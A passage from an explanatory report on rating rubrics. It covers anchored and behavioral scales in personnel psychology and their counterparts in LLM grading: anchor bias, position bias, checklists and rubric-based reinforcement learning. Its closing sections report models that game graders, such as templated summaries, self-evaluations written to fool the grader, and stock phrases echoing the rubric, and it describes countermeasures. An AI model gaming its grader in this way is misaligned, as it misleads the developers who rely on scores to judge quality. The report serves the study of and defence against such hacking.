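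*Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1989) reports two follow-up studies that changed the anchors on one dimension and looked for bias in the ratings of other dimensions. The studies found no sign that the bias spread, and the paper concludes that this kind of bias would not substantially affect ratings in organizations. Later that year, Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig published *Behaviorally Anchored Bias*, a replication and extension of the 1987 experiment.

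The conclusion about organizations is reasonable for overall scores. If a misleading anchor raises a worker's rapport score by one point and the bank averages seven dimensions, the overall score rises by only 0.14 points. The conclusion is less reassuring if the bank uses the rapport score itself to decide who needs coaching. But Murphy and Constans chose anchors to match their tapes, and an anchor collected from other workers will seldom match an atypical act so closely.

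### Examples mistaken for requirements

Raters can also mark people down for not doing what the anchor describes. Each anchor is meant as one example of many possible behaviors, but raters treat it as the concrete standard for a score, according to a 1989 observation by Hauenstein and Foti that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Later researchers suggested that this confusion is one reason people dislike using a BARS.

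A supervisor who treats the top rapport anchor as a requirement will never give a 5 to a worker who had no bereaved callers, however good the calls were. Smith and Kendall's "could be expected to" wording prevents this only if the supervisor takes it seriously.

Hoffman and colleagues' own scales avoid the problem because their examples aren't tied to scale points, but raters then have to decide for themselves what separates a 4 from a 5.

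An AI grader could make the same mistake with a reference answer, so the BiGGen-Bench prompt presents that answer only as an example.

### Anchors that no longer fit

If the bank uses its rapport scale for its web chat team, the top anchor won't fit because nobody on that team can ring a customer back. Supervisors can ignore the anchor and have no guide to the top of the scale, or take it literally and never give a 5. Borman and Vallon suspected a similar mismatch in the hospital trial they reported in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*.

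A company that collects ratings from each manager's supervisor and subordinates often uses one form for many jobs and professions. Hoffman and colleagues point out that it is hard to find concrete acts that deserve the same score in every job.

AI rubrics are even easier to reuse, since a developer can copy one into a new project in seconds. But a sample reply that comforts a grieving user is a poor guide to answering someone who is angry about a refund. General descriptors usually transfer better, though they can fail too. Salamandra's requirement of a single-sentence summary didn't even fit all three versions of its own task.

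### What could mislead a grader that has the text

An AI grader doesn't rate from memory, but it could still mistakenly treat one passage that matches an anchor as enough evidence for that level. This is most likely to matter when the grader scores something long and uneven, such as a conversation with 20 replies, because a single short answer has less room for an atypical passage.

In *Revisiting Rating Format Research* (Parrill, 1999), 90 people read descriptions of fictional teachers and then rated them on a computer. A plain graphic scale with no anchors gave higher interrater reliability than a BARS, and higher accuracy on some measures. Parrill didn't use misleading anchors, and the raters may have forgotten some of what they read. But the result gives no reason to expect anchors to become helpful when the performance is in writing.

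Models also have weaknesses with no close parallel in the experiment on lectures. Their scores can shift toward the score of an example in the prompt, and they can choose a level by its number or position instead of its description. Researchers have tested these effects directly.

### The pull of a scored example

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with a problem they met while grading a financial advice assistant. Adding one sample answer worth a 4 to the prompt changed the scores of unrelated answers.

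They then tested five graders with reference answers at every level of a 5-point scale. The benchmarks already included reference answers for a score of 5. For the lower levels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit each level's description and checking that it fit.

When the reference answer was worth between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the reference answer's score. This is the AI result most similar to the 1987 one, because in both cases a concrete performance with a score attached pulled other scores toward that score. But the 1987 anchors described things the lecturer had done, while these reference answers were other answers to the same question, so the pull doesn't depend on the anchor closely matching the work being graded.

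A reference answer with a score of 5 didn't cause the same clustering. It changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen-Bench, more than any other change Li and colleagues made to that grader's prompt. Agreement with human scores still improved, so a large shift in scores doesn't prove bias.

Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark reference answers, which seems to conflict with the essay and interview studies, where examples from across the scale worked best. The likely explanation is that scores cluster around a single middling example, while a low, a middle and a high example pull scores toward different points on the scale. A developer with room for only one example should probably choose one that earned full marks.

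### Order, labels and direction

A rubric's layout can affect scores even when its meaning stays the same. Li and colleagues listed the levels from 5 down to 1, and separately replaced the numbers with letters. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, changed the order of the levels, and also the order of the criteria in prompts that score several at once.

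| Change | Grader and benchmark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | GPT-4o, BiGGen-Bench | 23.6% of scores changed |
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | Qwen3 8B, BiGGen-Bench | 46.2% of scores changed |
| Letters instead of numbers | GPT-4o, BiGGen-Bench | 18.2% of scores changed |
| Letters instead of numbers | Qwen3 8B, BiGGen-Bench | 30.5% of scores changed |
| 1 means excellent | Gemma 4 31B, SummEval | 19.2% of scores changed |
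| Criteria in a different order | Qwen3.5 9B, SummEval | One criterion's average moved by up to 0.80 points out of 5 |

These percentages exaggerate the effect of layout, because a grader may also change some scores when it is given the same prompt twice. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* measured this by repeating the original prompt. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores on the unchanged prompt but kept only 80.8% after the reversal, so the reversal added about 17 percentage points of disagreement. GPT-5.4 kept a similar share after the reversal, 81.9%, but it had repeated only 86.2% on the unchanged prompt, so the reversal added only about 4 points.

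The reversal added more than two points of disagreement in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven graders and five benchmarks. On SummEval, the reversal affected six of the seven graders least when they judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, and most when they judged coherence or relevance. A grader can check consistency against the article, so it may rely less on what a 5 usually means. This explanation is only a hypothesis in the study, and the safety scores on BiGGen-Bench don't fit it, because they changed a lot even though the criteria were fairly explicit.

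The test with 1 as the top score shows that part of a grader's score can come from the number and not from the description beside it, although no sensible developer would use such a scale and people would make mistakes on it too. If a developer writes an unusually strict description of a 5, some graders will probably follow it only partly.

Xu and colleagues measured whether AI graders prefer scores in certain positions by listing five levels in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A grader with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. No single order suits every model, because GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

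Telling the graders to ignore the order hardly helped. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third, although concrete examples may introduce a different bias.

### How much the layout matters

Layout affects agreement with human graders less than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues listed the levels from 5 to 1, nearly half of Qwen3 8B's scores on BiGGen-Bench changed, but its correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.542 to 0.559.

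Order matters more when a developer uses scores to choose the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues compared the usual order with an average over ten orders and found that the top answer out of four changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and benchmark. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores for four answers often tie and averaging over ten orders usually separates them.

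Averaging over different orders is also the best-supported remedy, though it helped little for graders with little preference for position. For graders that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in correlation that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reports that averaging scores from the normal and reversed scales raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though never by more than 0.04. The averaged score uses two runs and is compared with a single run, so some of the gain may come from averaging two runs rather than from reversing the scale.

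Li and colleagues also suggest trying unconventional labels, such as Roman numerals, but the case for this is weak. On BiGGen-Bench, Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by 0.003 and lowered Qwen3 8B's by 0.025. Requiring evidence for each score may be more useful. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests a method that does this. The method's scores stayed more stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or reordered the criteria, but it didn't improve agreement with people for every dataset and model.

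### Responses that echo the rubric

A response can use a descriptor's words without meeting it. To reach the top level of the repaired empathy rubric, a chatbot must name the user's feeling and connect it to what they described. A chatbot could write, "I want to name your feeling and connect it to what you described," and then do neither. No such phrases were planted in the experiments above, and the indirect evidence on whether they mislead graders is mixed.

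*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader's verdict changes when an answer stops meeting a criterion. For each of 493 health conversations, Mistral 7B wrote one answer to satisfy a yes/no criterion and another to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts for only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

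A small model wrote the pairs, so some may have been faulty, and Qwen2.5 7B is a small, dated grader. Even so, its verdicts often seem to have depended on something other than whether the answer met the criterion. Such a grader might well reward an answer for resembling the rubric.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports more reassuring results on surface features. In the scoring system it examined, longer words and more complex sentences made little or no difference to scores. Repeating text generally lowered them, and off-topic answers often got the lowest possible score. But copying the rubric is more targeted than using impressive vocabulary, so a system that resists impressive vocabulary could still reward copying. The risk is greatest when developers train a model on the grader's scores, because training can produce high-scoring phrases that no person would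 think of.

### Checking a rubric for these faults

Suppose a developer scores whole conversations on how well a chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, and the rubric has a sample reply beside the 5. To find out whether that sample misleads the grader, the developer writes two samples that are equally good but worded differently:

- Sample A: "You sound worn out after three nights at the hospital."
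- Sample B: "No wonder you're worn out, with three nights at the hospital behind you."

The developer then takes 60 conversations in which the chatbot was mostly cold, and makes two extra copies of each. One copy has a single kind reply worded like A and adapted to the user's situation, and the other has the same reply worded like B. The grader scores every copy twice, once with each sample in the rubric. People score the copies too, using the rubric without any sample reply so that it can't bias them. These are invented average scores:

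| Conversation | Grader with sample A | Grader with sample B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One reply worded like A | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| One reply worded like B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

People score a cold conversation with one kind reply at 2.2, slightly higher than they would without that reply. The grader gives it 2.6 even when the reply's wording doesn't match the rubric's sample, so it gives a single untypical reply 0.4 points too much credit. Matching the sample's wording adds another 0.5. Each reply gets the higher score only when its own sample is in the rubric, so the increase isn't due to one reply being better than the other.

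If the wording effect has a standard deviation of 0.9 across the 60 conversations, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.7, so it is unlikely to be chance. To correct for it, the developer could remove the sample or add several others with different wording. The extra 0.4 needs a different fix, such as an instruction to base the score on the chatbot's usual behavior throughout the conversation.

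A similar test shows whether the grader treats the sample as a requirement. The developer collects conversations that people scored 5 but contain nothing like the sample, then runs the grader on them with and without the sample. If the average falls from 4.8 to 4.3 when the sample is present, the grader is penalizing good replies for differing from it.

To test whether the order of the levels affects scores, the developer needs to rerun the grader with the original order as well as with the order reversed. For example, a grader might score 300 ordinary conversations twice with the same prompt and give 92% of them the same score both times. If only 80% of scores match the first run when the levels are listed from 5 to 1, reversing the order has added about 12 percentage points of disagreement to the 8 that occur anyway.

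The developer should also compare the two averages and, if they differ, keep one order when tracking averages over time, just as with the range of numbers. Picking the best reply to each user is more sensitive to order, so averaging scores over three to five random orders is worthwhile for that task.

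## Choosing between graded levels and yes/no checks

A rubric writer who can't describe the difference between a 3 and a 4 can replace the scale with several smaller questions, as Salamandra's team did for some criteria. Similarly, some psychologists in the 1970s began asking supervisors how often a worker did particular things instead of how good the worker was.

### Reporting how often a behavior occurs

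The behavioral observation scale, or BOS, grew out of work with forestry crews. According to Latham (2001), managers rejected Smith and Kendall's format because they thought it was unsuitable as a checklist for crews managing themselves. A BOS lists several behaviors under each dimension. Raters report how often each behavior occurs, typically on a five-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always", and the ratings are added up to give a score.

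For rapport, a supervisor at the bank might report that a worker often asks about things callers mention but seldom lets them finish explaining. The supervisor doesn't have to decide whether to rate the worker a 3 or a 4. Latham and Wexley argued that a BOS is simpler to use than an anchored or plain scale because the rater only has to observe and record.

Bernardin and Kane disagreed, and Latham, Saari and Fay (1980) replied in *BOS, BES, and Baloney* that they had cited no psychometric data. Murphy, Martin and Garcia (1982) then supplied such data in *Do behavioral observation scales measure observation?*, from two experiments in which 91 students rated videotaped lectures. They used the first experiment to build a behavioral observation scale (BOS) for clarity and speaking style. In the second, students rated lectures on both the BOS and a plain scale, either immediately or after a delay.

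Students' BOS ratings correlated more strongly with their general judgments when they had to rely more on memory. If a BOS recorded only observations, delay should have made the reports less complete, but no more like general judgments. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people remember the behaviors that fit their overall impression, so a BOS measures judgments about traits more than it measures observation.

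This fits the National Research Council's suggestion that supervisors reconstruct behavior from their judgments of character. Pulakos found that training can help raters count behaviors, but a supervisor can't keep dozens of counts for a year.

Splitting a dimension into behaviors doesn't necessarily reduce halo either. Birkenbach (1984), in *Halo, Central Tendency, and Leniency in Performance Appraisal*, had nine supervisors rate 30 factory charge hands on a plain scale and, a week later, on a 40-item BOS. The average correlation between the seven dimensions was 0.51 on the plain scale and about 0.66 on the BOS. The difference was not statistically significant, and a score that combines several items can correlate more highly because it contains less random error. But the BOS showed no sign of the reduction in halo that supporters of behavior-based scales expected.

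An AI grader can count behaviors much more literally. To score a 20-reply conversation, a developer can have the grader check each reply separately and then calculate the share of replies that acknowledge the user's feelings. The grader can still misjudge a reply, but it doesn't have to estimate the total from a general impression.

### Hiding the levels from the rater

The mixed standard scale, which Blanz and Ghiselli introduced in 1972, also breaks a rating into smaller judgments, but then converts them back into a level. For each dimension, it has three statements describing good, average and poor performance, and it mixes the statements for all dimensions in one list. The rater says whether the person is better than each statement, fits it or is worse.

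Finley reproduces the statements for diligence. The good one describes "a real workhorse" who does much more than the job requires. The average one describes someone industrious but not exceptionally so, and the poor one someone with "a touch of laziness". A researcher then converts the three answers into a score:

| Compared with the good statement | Compared with the average statement | Compared with the poor statement | Score |
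|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | 7 |
| Fits | Better | Better | 6 |
| Worse | Better | Better | 5 |
| Worse | Fits | Better | 4 |
| Worse | Worse | Better | 3 |
| Worse | Worse | Fits | 2 |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | 1 |

Three answers to each of three statements make 27 possible patterns, 20 of which are illogical. If a rater says that someone is better than the workhorse but worse than the slightly lazy worker, either the rater has misread something or the statements don't belong on one scale. Blanz found that ratings with fewer illogical answers were more closely related to the workers' test scores.

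Hiding the order seems to do little to prevent leniency and halo, which was its purpose. In *Modifications in the format of the mixed standard scale* (Dickinson and Glebocki, 1990), 833 students rated their instructors, and disguising the dimensions made no significant difference to leniency, halo or the number of illogical patterns. Finley gave supervisors of store managers the same general statements in scattered form and on an open 7-point scale, and the open scale had higher interrater reliability. *Effects of Standard Extremity on Mixed Standard Scale Performance Ratings* (Barnes-Farrell and Weiss, 1983) also reviews earlier studies in which low agreement between raters was a consistent problem.

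The illogical patterns are still useful in AI rubrics. The repaired empathy scale can become four yes/no questions, each meant to mark one step up from level 1: does the reply mention what happened, offer sympathy, name the feeling, and connect the feeling to what the user described? Of the 16 possible answer patterns, only five fit the scale, from four "no" answers to four "yes" answers.

A reply such as "I'm so sorry, you must be heartbroken" gets no, yes, yes, no. Each answer is correct, but the pattern is illogical because the reply earns a 4 for naming the feeling without meeting level 2, which requires a mention of what happened. A grader that assigned the 4 directly would not have exposed this problem. Mentioning the event is evidently not a step toward naming the feeling, so the author should redefine level 2 as acknowledging the distress in any way.

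### Adding up weighted checks

Most AI checklists don't convert the answers into a level. They add them up. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIFESEARCH*, test AI research agents on 203 tasks from everyday life and work, with an average of 19.8 pass/fail criteria for each task. The score for a report is:

score = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*

Here *y* is 1 if the report passes a criterion and 0 if it fails, and *w* is the criterion's weight, which an annotator sets between 0 and 1.

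Suppose a rubric has three yes/no checks for a chatbot's reply to a user whose dog died: it names the feeling (weight 1.0), gives no unrequested advice (0.6) and invites the user to say more (0.4). A reply that calls the user heartbroken and then suggests exercise passes only the first check and scores 1.0/2.0, or 0.5. "Do you want to tell me about it?" passes only the other two and also scores 0.5. By setting these weights, the rubric's author has decided in advance that withholding advice and inviting the user to say more are together worth as much as naming the feeling. With a five-level scale, the grader would make that judgment when it read the replies.

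A sum also lets strengths make up for serious faults. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights in Autorubric for this reason. If mocking the user has a weight of −1.0, a reply that passes the last two checks but mocks the user scores 0, because the penalty lowers the numerator but not the denominator.

Their tool also lets the grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and can leave that criterion out of both sums. A check for how a bank worker treats bereaved callers would then not count against a worker who had no such callers.

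Writing good checks can take as much work as writing levels. LifeSearch's 4,014 criteria took more than 4,500 hours of human work, or over an hour per criterion, though that total includes work on the tasks.

Graders also make many mistakes on individual checks. Two or three experts labelled 402 of LifeSearch's criteria and initially disagreed about 65. After they settled these by discussion, the best AI grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched their labels 84% of the time. If its errors were independent and canceled on average, a score based on 20 equally weighted checks would typically be about 8 percentage points off, and an average over all 203 tasks would be less than 1 point off. This averaging may help explain why Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the benchmark's overall ranking and human rankings.

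But checklists also produce errors in the same direction, and those don't cancel out. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports by OpenAI's research agent on 65 research questions, using 931 yes/no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reports an average score of 0.62, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 0.77. A developer who replaces levels with checks still needs to test how severe the grader is.

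### Comparisons of the two formats

The largest reported advantage for checklists is in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved questions in biomedicine. AI graders first scored answers on a few abstract dimensions, then used a checklist written for each question and fixed before grading. The correlation between different graders' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

The switch changed the content of the criteria as well as their format. The checklist listed the points and uncertainties that an answer to that particular question should mention, while the dimensions were the same for every question and had no fixed reference point. Question-specific level descriptors might have brought much of the same gain. The developers also hadn't yet compared the scores with human experts', so the graders may have agreed with each other while using a checklist that measured the wrong things.

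*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares an AI grader with people on both formats, using simulated medical consultations. On a clinical examination checklist, GPT-4o-mini's scores for 67 dialogues had an intraclass correlation of 0.41 with human scores. The correlation rose to 0.85 when the researchers included only cases with a patient and no documents to analyze. On 1 to 5 ratings of naturalness, fluency and coherence, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people was generally poor.

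But the human raters hardly agreed with one another about language either. Their intraclass correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13 on the 12 dialogues, so there was no reliable human score for the model to match. The checklist may have done better because it asked about clinical actions, which are easier to verify than naturalness, whether scored with graded levels or yes/no checks.

Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test has the same difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Exact matches are easier with two options than with several, and one criterion can't represent all yes/no checks. The model also did very well on naturalness, a graded criterion, when agreement was measured by weighted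 kappa.

A three-level scale is a possible compromise. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) uses scores of 0, 1 and 2 because an earlier benchmark found that GPT-4's scores on a 10-point scale distinguished only three groups of answers. OpenBioRQ's checklist also allows half credit for partly met criteria. In the item-response-theory study, seven newer graders were more reliable with five levels than with three, so three shouldn't be the default for every dimension.

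Some of the benefit attributed to checklists comes from judging each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on CheckEval, a checklist-based grader, as evidence that this reduces halo effects. Developers can also judge criteria with graded levels separately, and Autorubric sends each criterion in its own request, whatever its format.

In a fairer comparison, one model would grade the same responses on one dimension twice, once with the requirements written as levels and once with the same requirements written as checks. People would need to rank the responses without seeing either rubric, because human scores based on one rubric would favor it.

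### Which qualities suit levels and which suit checks

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and levels where the gradations mean something. Applied to the bank and the chatbot, their advice leads to choices like these:

| What the developer wants to know | Example | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | Gives a crisis line when a user mentions suicide | Yes/no |
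| Whether something is absent | Doesn't reveal another customer's details | Yes/no |
| Whether something is correct | States the right overdraft fee | Yes/no |
| How far a quality goes | Acknowledges the user's feeling | Levels |
| Whether two aims are in balance | Is honest about the customer's mistake without being harsh | Levels |
| What the tone is like | Stays warm through a long complaint | Levels |

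Balance is particularly hard to check item by item. A reply can pass both "mentions the mistake" and "expresses sympathy" yet contain so much sympathy that the customer misses the mention of the mistake. Neither check covers how the two parts fit together.

A yes/no question can still depend on subjective judgment. Among the 931 research criteria, Sonnet and Gemini disagreed on 28% of those that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. The Korean rubric's two-level item on "appropriate" phrasing had the same problem. When a question depends on a word such as "appropriate", "sufficient" or "clear", the grader still has to judge a matter of degree and decide how much is enough for a yes.

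Yes/no checks can also miss a general fault because they are too narrow. A summary could contain every required fact and pass, even if it is three times too long. Asking the grader directly about length may not be enough, because Gemini 3 Flash recognized only 14% of the replies labelled too long in the chatbot test. Code can count words exactly, so a length limit shouldn't depend on a grader.

Many rubrics should use both formats. The bank could check whether each worker verified the caller's identity and quoted the right fee, then rate rapport on five levels. It should report these results separately so that passing the checks doesn't hide poor rapport.

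### Tied scores in training

The choice matters more when developers use the scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A widely used approach has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

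Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses all get a 4 out of 5, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice developers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

Such ties can be common. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2023 finding that AI graders tend to concentrate on one score, and give whole numbers that tie even when the prompt asks for decimals. If each response independently has an 80% chance of getting a 4, every response will get a 4 in 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight. But with groups of eight, the developer has to generate and grade twice as many responses.

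Ten yes/no checks might give the same four responses totals of 7, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The model now has something to learn from, but the last response may have scored higher because it was better or because it included an extra paragraph that happened to satisfy one more check.

The extra point could also be a grading mistake. Suppose all four responses really pass the same checks and the grader gets each check wrong 16% of the time, about the error rate of LifeSearch's best grader. If the mistakes are independent, they alone will give the totals a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than the 0.7 in this example. Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds to the problem, because totals of 7, 8, 8 and 9 then produce the same advantages as totals of 2, 5, 5 and 8, and a difference of one doubtful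 check affects training as much as a difference of three.

Averaging repeated scores on a five-level scale can also break ties, with the same risk that the new differences are noise. Once the model passes every yes/no check, its responses all get the same score, so a developer will need harder checks as the model improves.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) presents a method that preserves distinctions between criteria when it combines their scores. The method uses exact rules instead of a model's judgment where possible. It shows the grader only the material needed for each criterion, which gives the model being trained fewer ways to influence the verdict.

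### A small training run with checks

Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to follow complicated instructions. Experts wrote about seven yes/no criteria for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash graded groups of eight responses. Grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The responses became a third shorter, so padding is unlikely to explain the gain. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

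The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers tested ten versions of the model on those 81 prompts and reported the best one, which makes a lucky result more likely. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the improvement was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. The run shows that yes/no checks can serve as a reward at low cost. It doesn't show whether they work better than level scores, because it had no comparison group trained on level scores.

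### Learning to satisfy the description

A model trained on a rubric can learn to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so passes the "well-organized" criterion whatever the answer contains. The paper also reports that when models were trained in the usual way, their rubric scores diverged from a quality measure not used in training, which it interprets as reward hacking.

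Models can also try to influence the grader directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, whose models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. He and colleagues added criteria to counter this. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites several more results from 2026, including models that satisfied a rubric's literal wording while the overall quality of their answers fell.

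The description of a 5 on a graded scale is an obvious target for a model to learn. A model trained on the empathy rubric could learn to begin every reply with "It makes sense that you feel sad, because your dog died." The sentence is kind the first time, but by the tenth reply it sounds mechanical, and it doesn't help a user who is now asking how to cancel the dog's insurance. A grader that sees only one reply at a time would still give each one a 5.

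The model can learn which openings work from the scores alone, without reading the rubric. If the rubric is published, later models may also train on its text and learn the top description directly. The evidence of hacking above comes from models trained on scores, mostly from lists of criteria, so it doesn't establish how much publication matters or whether levels are easier to exploit than checks.

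Either graded levels or a checklist could be easier for a model to exploit. With graded levels, the model has one target, the top description, and a phrase that meets it earns the full reward. A checklist has more targets, but each is narrower and may be easier to satisfy with a stock sentence. A grader using levels can mark down a reply that feels formulaic if the description leaves room for that judgment, while a grader that follows a checklist strictly has to pass it.

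*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent hacking by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template always scores well. It scores every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair. Fewer criteria can produce more ties, so the method works best with a long list of criteria. *RubricArmor* instead looks for weaknesses in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

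Whichever format a developer uses, they need a measure of quality that isn't used in training. They could have people compare responses from before and after training, without knowing which is which or seeing the rubric. If the rubric score has risen from 0.7 to 0.9 but people prefer the new responses only half the time, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without getting better at the task.
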